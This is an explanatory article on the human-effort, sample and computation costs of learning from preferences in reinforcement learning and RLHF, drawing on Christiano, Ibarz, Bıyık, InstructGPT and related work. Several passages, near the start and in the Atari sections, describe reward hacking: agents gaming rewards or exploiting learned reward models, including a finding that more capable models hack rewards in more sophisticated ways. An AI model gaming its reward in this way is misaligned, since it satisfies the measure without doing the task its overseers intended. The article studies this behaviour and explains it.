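# The costs of learning from human preferences in reinforcement learning: expert effort, sample efficiency and computation

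## How learning from preferences works and what it spends

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program on tasks where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to measure. A person looks at two examples of what the program does and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the first program learns to behave in ways that score highly. Developers of chat assistants use this method to train language models and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as the broader term, which also covers learning from ratings, corrections and advice.

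Ordinary reinforcement learning involves no such person. An agent (the program in training) is in some situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A policy produces a sequence of situations and actions called a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment or clip. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trajectories, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that collected more total reward. Someone has to supply the reward, though no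 one needs to know the right policy in advance.

### Why a numeric reward can be hard to write

The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but it's much less clear what to write for a robot that tidies a kitchen. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty to a few causes.

The best known is reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Wirth and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for removing all the dirt its camera can see, and so can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes a real case from a boat-racing game, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made famous. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward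 Hacking in AI*, found that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

An agent rewarded only for success learns nothing if it never succeeds by accident, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these extra rewards often go to behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, which gives the agent new loopholes to exploit.

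Most real tasks also have several goals. A reward for driving has to combine safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules into one number, as *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes. Designers rarely know how many seconds of delay are worth one hard braking, so they guess some weights, train a policy, look at the result and guess again. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran eight simple sanity checks on published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. In a cancer-treatment problem that Wirth and colleagues cite, the patient's death should be avoided above all else, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite one.

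Comparisons spare people this work. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that a numeric signal holds a lot of information and that algorithms can maximise it efficiently. A preference needs no scale and is usually easier for a person to give, but it does not show which of the agent's decisions led to it.

### The preference loop

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. It runs as a cycle:

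1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts two clips from them and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". Each such request is a preference query, and the answer is a label. The system throws the "can't tell" answers away.
3. A reward model, usually a neural network, trains on all the labels so far until its scores agree with them as well as possible.
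4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores, exactly as if the environment had supplied them. The changed policy behaves differently, which gives new clips to compare.

The reward model saves human effort. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to score all of it. Instead, the reward model learns from a modest number of human judgments and scores behaviour that no person has looked at.

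The cycle has to repeat because, as the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike anything in the early clips, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally endlessly. Researchers call collection offline when all the labels come in before the policy trains, and online when labels keep arriving while it trains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, and notes that good preference data is expensive and slow to collect in bulk.

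The cycle differs slightly for a language model. Lambert explains that the situation is a prompt, the whole written answer counts as a single action, and the answer normally has no influence on the next prompt. The policy also starts as a capable model rather than from random behaviour. Trainers usually penalise it for drifting far from that starting point, partly because the reward model is only reliable for text similar to what people have judged.

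### Turning choices into scores

A reward model outputs numbers, but the labels contain only choices, so something has to connect the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the reward model's scores over each clip to get totals R_A and R_B. The model then assumes that a person prefers clip A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

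This example uses made-up scores for two clips of a walking robot, with three moments in each. Clip A scores 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, a total of 2.0. Clip B scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

Training compares this prediction with the actual answer by means of the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the answer becomes more surprising:

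$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if the person chose B. Both are one half for a tie. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person picks B. A tie gives the average, 0.81. Training adjusts the network to lower the sum of these losses over all the labels. After training on a choice of A, the difference between the clips' predicted rewards might grow from 1 to 1.5, lowering the loss on this pair to 0.20.

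In the example, the robot did worse in the first moment of clip A than in the first moment of clip B (0.2 against 0.5), but the label can't show this. Only the totals enter the formula, so a vote for A pushes up all three of its scores equally, including the low first one. Other comparisons are needed to determine which moments deserved the credit, and this is one reason a single label gives little information.

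Adding the same constant to both totals also changes nothing, because the formula depends only on their difference. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) go further and do not claim to recover the person's true reward. The learner ends up with one of the reward functions that would have produced the same choices.

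People also choose the wrong clip by accident. If the reward model scores clip A 10 points above clip B and the person accidentally chooses B, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10 for that label, which is enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of either answer then never falls below 5%, so the loss for a single label can't exceed about 3.

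### Learning without a reward model

Wirth and colleagues describe two older alternatives to learning scores from comparisons. One is to learn the policy directly, for instance by keeping a pool of candidate policies, asking people to compare trajectories from pairs of them, and creating new candidates from the winners. This takes many answers, because comparing two policies doesn't help judge the next pair. The other is to learn the preference relation itself: a classifier predicts which of two actions a person would favour in a given situation, and the policy takes the action that wins the most pairings.

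A reward model can score new behaviour without more human feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, hardly anyone used direct policy learning for a long time, until language-model researchers took it up again with methods such as direct preference optimization.

### Four budgets

All of this draws on four separate budgets.

Demonstrations are examples of the desired behaviour that a person performs or writes. The loop above uses none, and Christiano and colleagues designed it for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but perhaps not perform it. In practice, language models are often trained on demonstrations first. According to Lambert, the classic recipe starts with roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people, and then uses comparisons on roughly 100,000 prompts.

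The labels in preference learning are people's answers to questions, and researchers mostly measure human effort by counting them. This count can mislead when some types of question take longer to answer than others, so *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by minutes of human time.

Environment interactions are the agent's experience, such as steps in a simulator, a physical robot's movements, or a language model's answers. Computation is the machine time used to produce that experience and to train the reward model and the policy.

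Saving one resource often uses more of another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise articles and wanted labels on its current behaviour, not on what it had written at the start. Before each of 2 million training episodes, the system therefore checked how many labels had arrived and, if there were too few, paused training until people caught up. The schedule required three quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch by the halfway point. The team also retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

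When the online and offline models were each trained with 60,000 labels, human judges preferred the online model's summaries about 65% of the time. Online collection brought no gain on simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. Ziegler and colleagues disliked collecting labels online and recommended a compromise, in which people label a large batch, the policy trains on it without new labels coming in, and then people label the next batch.

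Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that smaller batches give better results but require training more models, until the approach becomes "computationally onerous". Their version of the scheme retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels, using everything collected so far. With 200,000 labels that makes about eight rounds, and the models work through roughly 4.5 times as much data as they would in one round at the end. With sixteen rounds it would be 8.5 times as much.

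The opposite extreme is to ask a person about everything the agent does. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, observe that this requires no extra environment interactions. However, the human workload then grows in step with the agent's experience, and training has to stop for an answer at every iteration. There can be a tradeoff between environment steps and human answers even when choosing between two sensible algorithms. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) proves guarantees for two methods, and the one with the better guarantee on steps has the worse guarantee on comparisons.

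The common complaint that preference learning is "sample inefficient" can therefore refer to either of two quantities, which Wang and colleagues distinguish. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that a method needs to reach a given performance. Query complexity is the number of human answers it needs. Many authors are less careful. Nabail and colleagues use "sample efficiency" for both, sometimes on the same page, while Asghari and colleagues call their work "sample-efficient", meaning that fewer than 20,000 labels from a simulated rater were as effective as 200,000.

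Suppose one method reaches the target after a million steps and 2,000 answers, and another after five million steps and 500 answers. In a fast simulator the second is probably better, since the extra steps take little time and people give 1,500 fewer answers. On a physical robot that takes one step a second, the extra four million steps would take about 46 days, and collecting 1,500 more answers would be the smaller burden.

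## What the first large experiments cost, compared with training on the true reward

Before 2017, preference learning usually needed 5 to 40 preferences for toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or swinging up a pendulum, according to Wirth and colleagues. The best results for a chess evaluator, a program that scores board positions, took 2.12 million. The evaluator weighed only 15 features, so that is about 141,000 preferences per feature.

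The 2.12 million chess preferences came from databases of professional games rather than from people answering individual questions. Annotators of these games mark a move as a mistake or a position as a slight or decisive advantage for one side. Such annotations are plentiful but noisy, and no algorithm had selected them to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty. In the toy problems, programs derived the preferences from the true reward, and several of the algorithms selected their own questions.

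The evaluator also had to learn long-term values. Wirth and colleagues note that immediate rewards often have a simpler structure and are easier to learn. For example, a reward for pole balancing only has to reflect whether the pole is upright now, while the value of a chess position depends on all the play that follows.

Neither number helps much in estimating the resources needed for a person to train a neural network on a complex task. Christiano and colleagues provided the first good evidence on this.

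### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used for grading. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Each robot task received 700 human labels and each game 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the team trained some agents with a simulated teacher and others on the true reward.

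Each comparison shows two Atari clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps. The agent trained for 50 million steps, of which people saw at most 0.55%. Watching all of them at normal speed would have taken about 926 hours.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The true rewards were fairly easy to learn because each was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities. The team had also removed the usual penalty for large torques, because a person can't see torque in a video.

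Atari was harder. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later tabulated the scores for six of the games alongside Christiano and colleagues' own comparison with the true reward, all with a simulated teacher.

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
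| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | The true reward is hard to learn from too |

In the seventh game, Space Invaders, the agent often passed the first level but never matched the true reward.

The extra 2,200 labels helped in only two of the six games. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered at least as much. Christiano and colleagues used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly. Ibarz and colleagues replaced it with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and used 6,800 labels. The score rose to 1,600 on Enduro and 100 on Breakout, but fell to 3,000 on BeamRider. Low scores in these experiments are therefore not always caused by the labels.

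Ibarz and colleagues made a second comparison on nine games, in which both agents also learned from the same human demonstrations. The agent trained on the true reward scored higher in seven, including Hero (106,000 to 35,000) and Seaquest (12,400 to 500). The researchers consider this comparison unfair to preference learning, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience while the true reward covered all of it. The agents did receive unequal information, but the comparison is still the relevant one for choosing a method, because anyone who already has a working reward program can run it on every step with almost no extra computation.

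### Human labels against simulated ones

Human labels were usually somewhat less effective than simulated ones. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

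Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, so too many could concentrate on a narrow range of situations. One contractor departed from the labelling schedule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and the robot's progress became irregular. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues use this case as an example of problems that don't arise with simulated teachers. A simulated teacher answers instantly and consistently, whereas people get tired or distracted and sometimes misunderstand the task.

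The exact number of simulated labels equivalent to one human label is uncertain. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

### Tasks with no reward to compare against

The team also tried three tasks that have no reward function, and labelled the clips themselves. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, needed 800 queries to learn to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

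OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a flip that was "a lot less elegant". In this one case, comparing clips took less human time than writing the reward and, in the researchers' opinion, gave a better result.

### Removing parts of the method

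To find out which parts mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time, using simulated labels.

Gathering labels only at the start of training did badly, as with the Pong agent that rallied endlessly.

Choosing the questions carefully did not always help. The full method trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and selected for comparison those on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the scheme because it was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's training.

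Replacing clips with single frames, which the team tried only on the robots, gave much worse results, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand the situation however short the clip was, so lengthening a very short clip added little judging time. Past a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The team chose roughly the shortest clip at which this growth began, which is why the clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds.

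The team also trained the reward model on scores instead of comparisons, using the exact total reward of each clip as its score. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better. A program produced the scores, so this experiment doesn't test how well people give scores.

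The paper also plots results for using one reward model instead of three and for removing one of the safeguards against overfitting, but does not discuss them.

### A bill of about $61

Christiano and colleagues gave the cost of one Atari experiment in a footnote. Training took about a day on a virtual machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month, or roughly $25 for the run. Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Training on the true reward would have cost only the $25 for computation, so learning from preferences cost about 2.4 times as much.

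They concluded from this that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, because even free labels would only cut the bill from $61 to $25. The conference version of the paper leaves out this argument, which depends heavily on the wage and the speed of labelling. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, which raises the cost of 5,000 labels from $36 to $48. If the task needed a specialist at $100 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $500, or 20 times the cost of computing.

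The footnote gives the price of a single successful run by people who already had working code. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes reproducing the work from scratch. He expected it to take three months of spare time, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on computing, which would pay for 34 of the $25 runs, and also had free use of a university cluster. One error in how he scaled the input to the reward model took a couple of months to find because the model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Near the end, he discovered that settings he had thought reliable worked in only one run out of three, so each test needed several runs.

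Much of this is normal for deep reinforcement learning, and Rahtz would have faced some of it with a numeric reward too. But the reward model adds a second network that can fail. Repeating an experiment with human feedback also requires new labels as well as new computing, if people are to judge the new agent's behavior.

The footnote also leaves out the work of defining the task. For Hopper, the contractors' instructions specified which joint counted as the robot's centre, gave first priority to moving it to the right, and used its height as a tiebreaker. Someone had to make these decisions, much as they would when writing a reward function. Atari contractors also had to play the game for five minutes before they started.

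Finally, the agent's experience took little time to collect, because the simulator fitted 926 hours of play into about a day. Collecting it on a physical robot would have taken much longer.

### Which step earned the preference

Preferences fall short of the true reward partly because a label doesn't show which steps of a clip led to it, as in the earlier example of the walking robot. This problem, called temporal credit assignment, matters because the policy usually trains on a score for each step.

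Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, illustrate it with segments of five steps. To put made-up numbers on their example, suppose a segment's total score is 3. Each step might score 0.6, or the first might score 3 and the others 0, or the first might score −2, the last 5 and the others 0. All three predict the same preference and give the same loss, so the label can't separate them, yet the policy would learn to repeat the first action under the second set of scores and to avoid it under the third.

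A numeric reward would resolve this by giving all five numbers. In the Atari experiments, each answer compared two 25-step clips, for which the true reward would have given 50 numbers.

Clips are harder to compare when they have different starting points, because one may look better just because it began in a better situation. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starts. Christiano and colleagues' clips almost never started from the same situation, but their method still worked. They told contractors to ignore how the agent had got there and judge only what happened in the clip.

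Longer clips give people more context but spread the credit over more steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of entire trajectories and suggests that spreading the credit this way caused the noise in its results.

Changing how the reward model is used can also reduce the ambiguity, without more labels. Taranovic and colleagues point out that the model learns from totals over segments but then has to score single steps, which is a different task. Its predictions were substantially better on whole segments, so they trained the policy on segment scores and outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots.

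### A reward model that goes stale

The other main reason is that the reward model's training data stays fixed while the policy changes. For example, a walking robot might fall over in most of its early clips. People prefer the clips in which it stays up, so the reward model learns to score upright posture highly. Once the robot no longer falls, every clip gets a high score, whether the robot is walking or standing still. The early labels were correct, but they contain little information about whether people prefer walking to standing still.

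To deal with this, Christiano and colleagues collected labels online, at a falling rate. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 did. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, 2,500 of them had dropped out of use. (The changing reward model also makes the scores on old experience out of date, which later methods fix by rescoring it.)

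Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. They took the model from a successful run, already trained on all its labels, froze it, and used it to train an agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found behaviour that the model scored highly but that lowered the real score. If labels had still been coming in, people could have marked such behaviour down as soon as it appeared. So a reward model good enough to train one agent may not be good enough to train the next, and the labelling effort can't always be shared across several agents.

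*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point theoretically for language models. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly has to make errors somewhere, and fitting it puts those errors where they matter least for the data it has. When the policy changes, the same errors may matter a great deal. If the labels all describe the old policy's behaviour, policy training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and experience.

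### When preferences beat the true reward

An agent could do better with a learned imitation of the reward than with the reward itself because the true reward, though it defines success, may be less useful to an agent that is just starting to learn. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their reward models gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent got useful feedback sooner. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards, or a setting that encouraged exploration, might also explain the difference, in which case the advantage would have little to do with preferences.

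People can add guidance of their own. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes a car, so it seldom earns any reward. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels beat the A3C agent trained on the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Human labels did significantly better than simulated ones on this task, although the true reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

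In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a more general explanation. They argue that people judge a clip less by its total reward than by its regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because each step away wastes two moves, one to go and one to come back.

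If labels reflect regret and the reward model treats them as sums of reward, it learns something other than the reward. It learns approximately the advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy collects from situation s, and Q* is the total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. A step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The agent no longer has to discover the long-term consequences of its actions, because each score already includes them. However, errors in the scores can mislead the agent. For example, if the best action in some situations scores slightly above 0, the agent may be able to increase its total by going round in circles.

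This may help explain good results with human labels. It can't explain why training on 1,400 simulated labels worked better than training on the true reward for the robots, because those labels were based on the total reward in each clip, not on regret.

Human guidance can also make an agent perform worse. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human labels were better than simulated ones in only one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their annotators chose the wrong clip 5 to 10% of the time, but these errors had little effect in most games. Well-meant guidance did more harm. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball for an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't count in the game's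 score, and the agent became passive.

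## When experts still have to demonstrate the task

Demonstrations are useful in preference learning, and sometimes indispensable, when the agent can't produce any behaviour worth preferring on its own. They aren't generally required. Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour, and one learned to do a backflip without a demonstration.

Comparisons became attractive partly because judging a task takes less skill than performing it, as Ibarz and colleagues point out. Some machines, such as a robot arm with seven joints, are also awkward to operate. People don't always want a machine to behave as they do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

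### Learning from demonstrations alone

If an expert can demonstrate the task, a policy can learn it without comparisons. The simplest method is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Its basic form, behavioural cloning, needs no reward and no further interaction with the environment. But a small mistake may take the policy into a situation the expert never entered, where it has no example to follow. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a known remedy, the DAgger algorithm, in which the expert keeps correcting the policy. This requires an expert who is always available, which is often impractical. Imitation also can't take the agent far beyond the expert's level.

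Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer the expert's goal. It assumes that the expert roughly maximises some reward, looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and trains a policy to maximise it. This can work better than copying in new situations, but a few demonstrations leave many situations uncovered. For example, demonstrations of merging in front of patient drivers give a car little information about what to do when a driver is aggressive.

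### The cold-start problem

Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row to open a door, with four possible moves each time, and nothing useful happens until the door opens. A policy that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If a person compares 500 pairs of attempts, the chance that even one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. The person will almost certainly answer "tie" 500 times, which takes about 40 minutes at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. A reward model that gives every attempt the same score fits these answers as well as possible, so training on them doesn't teach it which moves help open the door.

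If the robot first imitates a demonstration and gets each of the ten moves right 90% of the time, it opens the door in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its attempts. About 45% of random pairs of attempts then contain one success and one failure, so roughly 227 of the 500 answers help the reward model distinguish success from failure.

A numeric reward given only when the door opens would run into the same problem. *InftyThink+* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when training language models to reason in several rounds with summaries in between. Without some examples to start from, the model often failed to write usable summaries, and its reward was sparse and noisy. Not every system needs such examples. About half of the papers tabulated in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents that do research, skipped them, but one of the others found them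 indispensable for complex web tasks.

Rare successes are harder to learn from with human preferences than with a programmed reward. A reward program registers the first success whenever it occurs, but a human annotator sees only a small sample of the agent's experience, less than 1% in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. The annotator would probably never see a rare success that lasted for a single clip.

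People can try to help by preferring attempts that look like progress, as the contractors did in Enduro. But in Ibarz and colleagues' harder games, the annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with preferences. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate them. People or a simulated teacher then compared clips of the agent's play. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory throughout training, so it kept learning from them as well as from its own experience.

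The team also used the demonstrations to create labels automatically. They took the 1,000 clips from the first 500 comparisons, paired each with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labelled the demonstration clip as better. This gave 1,000 extra labels without taking any of the annotator's time.

The table shows the results with 6,800 simulated labels plus the automatic ones. The playing times assume 15 steps a second, as Ibarz and colleagues do. The last column describes how adding demonstrations to preferences changed the results.

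| Game | Episodes | Minutes of play | Expert's average score | Agent's score | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 20 | 33,220 | 3,000 | No progress without them |
| Private Eye | 5 | 12 | 72,415 | 52,000 | No progress without them |
| Hero | 5 | 37 | 71,023 | 35,000 | Large gain |
| Qbert | 5 | 84 | 89,210 | 14,000 | Large gain |
| BeamRider | 4 | 43 | 16,204 | 4,100 | Not significant |
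| Breakout | 9 | 12 | 38 | 85 | Not significant |
| Pong | 3 | 20 | −8 | 19 | Not significant |
| Seaquest | 7 | 64 | 74,374 | 500 | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | 5 | 47 | 641 | 1,200 | Harmful |

Exploration mattered most in the four games at the top. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most pairs of clips contained no reward. In Enduro, the expert played rather poorly, so imitation held the agent back. With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining preferences with imitation beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

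Demonstrating all nine games took about 5.6 hours, while 6,800 labels for a single game would take about nine. The saving was clearest in Qbert, where the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels, the smallest set, than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. That amounts to about 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. However, they don't count the time the expert spent learning to play, and most of the labels came from a simulated teacher.

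A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. The quality and handling of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. The automatic labels helped in Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, because the expert never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. The team also found by accident that, in games that depended on demonstrations, the agent's score could drop to zero if the on-screen score was hidden slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own view.

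### One demonstration, then questions

Bıyık and colleagues worked on robots, where demonstrations are harder to collect. Their method, DemPref, uses one or a few demonstrations to form a rough estimate of what the person wants, then refines that estimate with preference queries.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and height above the table. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it keeps a probability for each possible set of them. A demonstration ξ changes these probabilities according to

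$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$$

Here w is a set of weights, Φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along the demonstration, and β sets how much to trust the demonstrator. Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely.

For example, two candidate sets of weights might start out equally likely, with β = 1. If the demonstration is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second, the first becomes e times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. The robot then shows two trajectories, and the person picks the left one. If that choice had a probability of 80% under the first set and 30% under the second, the probability of the first set rises to 88%.

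The order matters because a robot that already has a demonstration can choose better questions. The demonstration itself contains the same information whether it comes first or last. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, starting with the demonstration gives at least as much information as ending with it. In simulations the advantage was consistent but small.

The reduction in queries was larger. With one simulated demonstration, 10 queries did as well as 30 without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. Using three demonstrations instead of one didn't always help, and it made learning worse in the robot-arm task. Good demonstrations were harder to produce with the arm, and the extra ones led the robot to put more probability on the wrong weights.

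Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people used a keyboard to steer a real robot arm, teaching it to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person tried both inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 queries. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred to use that system in future. Many had struggled to control the arm. The robot trained only on demonstrations often learned to put too much weight on the obstacle, and in one test it made no attempt to reach the goal.

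But participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use. The system needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes of waiting for 15 questions, and several participants complained about the wait. The study also had no group that used only preference questions, so it shows only the benefit of adding questions to demonstrations. The evidence for adding a demonstration to questions comes from the simulations.

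Macuglia and colleagues analysed the same combination mathematically. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, learns a policy by imitation and then compares only policies that behave similarly to it. With n demonstrations, the allowed distance from the imitated policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. Over T rounds of comparison, it is at most about

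$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. γ_min is the probability of the rarest situation and action in the expert's behaviour. With 1,000 rounds, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 makes the first term about 2.6 times smaller and the second 10 times smaller.

This guarantee assumes that the expert behaves optimally. In simulations of four tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation or preferences alone, but weaker demonstrations helped less. If the search stayed too close to the imitated policy, it could exclude the best policy.

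### Who wrote the examples for InstructGPT

Before any of this training, a language model can continue text from the internet, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Demonstrations give it examples of answers to learn from.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations and rank answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They chose contractors who recognised sensitive content, agreed with the researchers' rankings and wrote good answers to delicate questions, but did not require expertise in any particular subject.

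| Training stage | Prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write an answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
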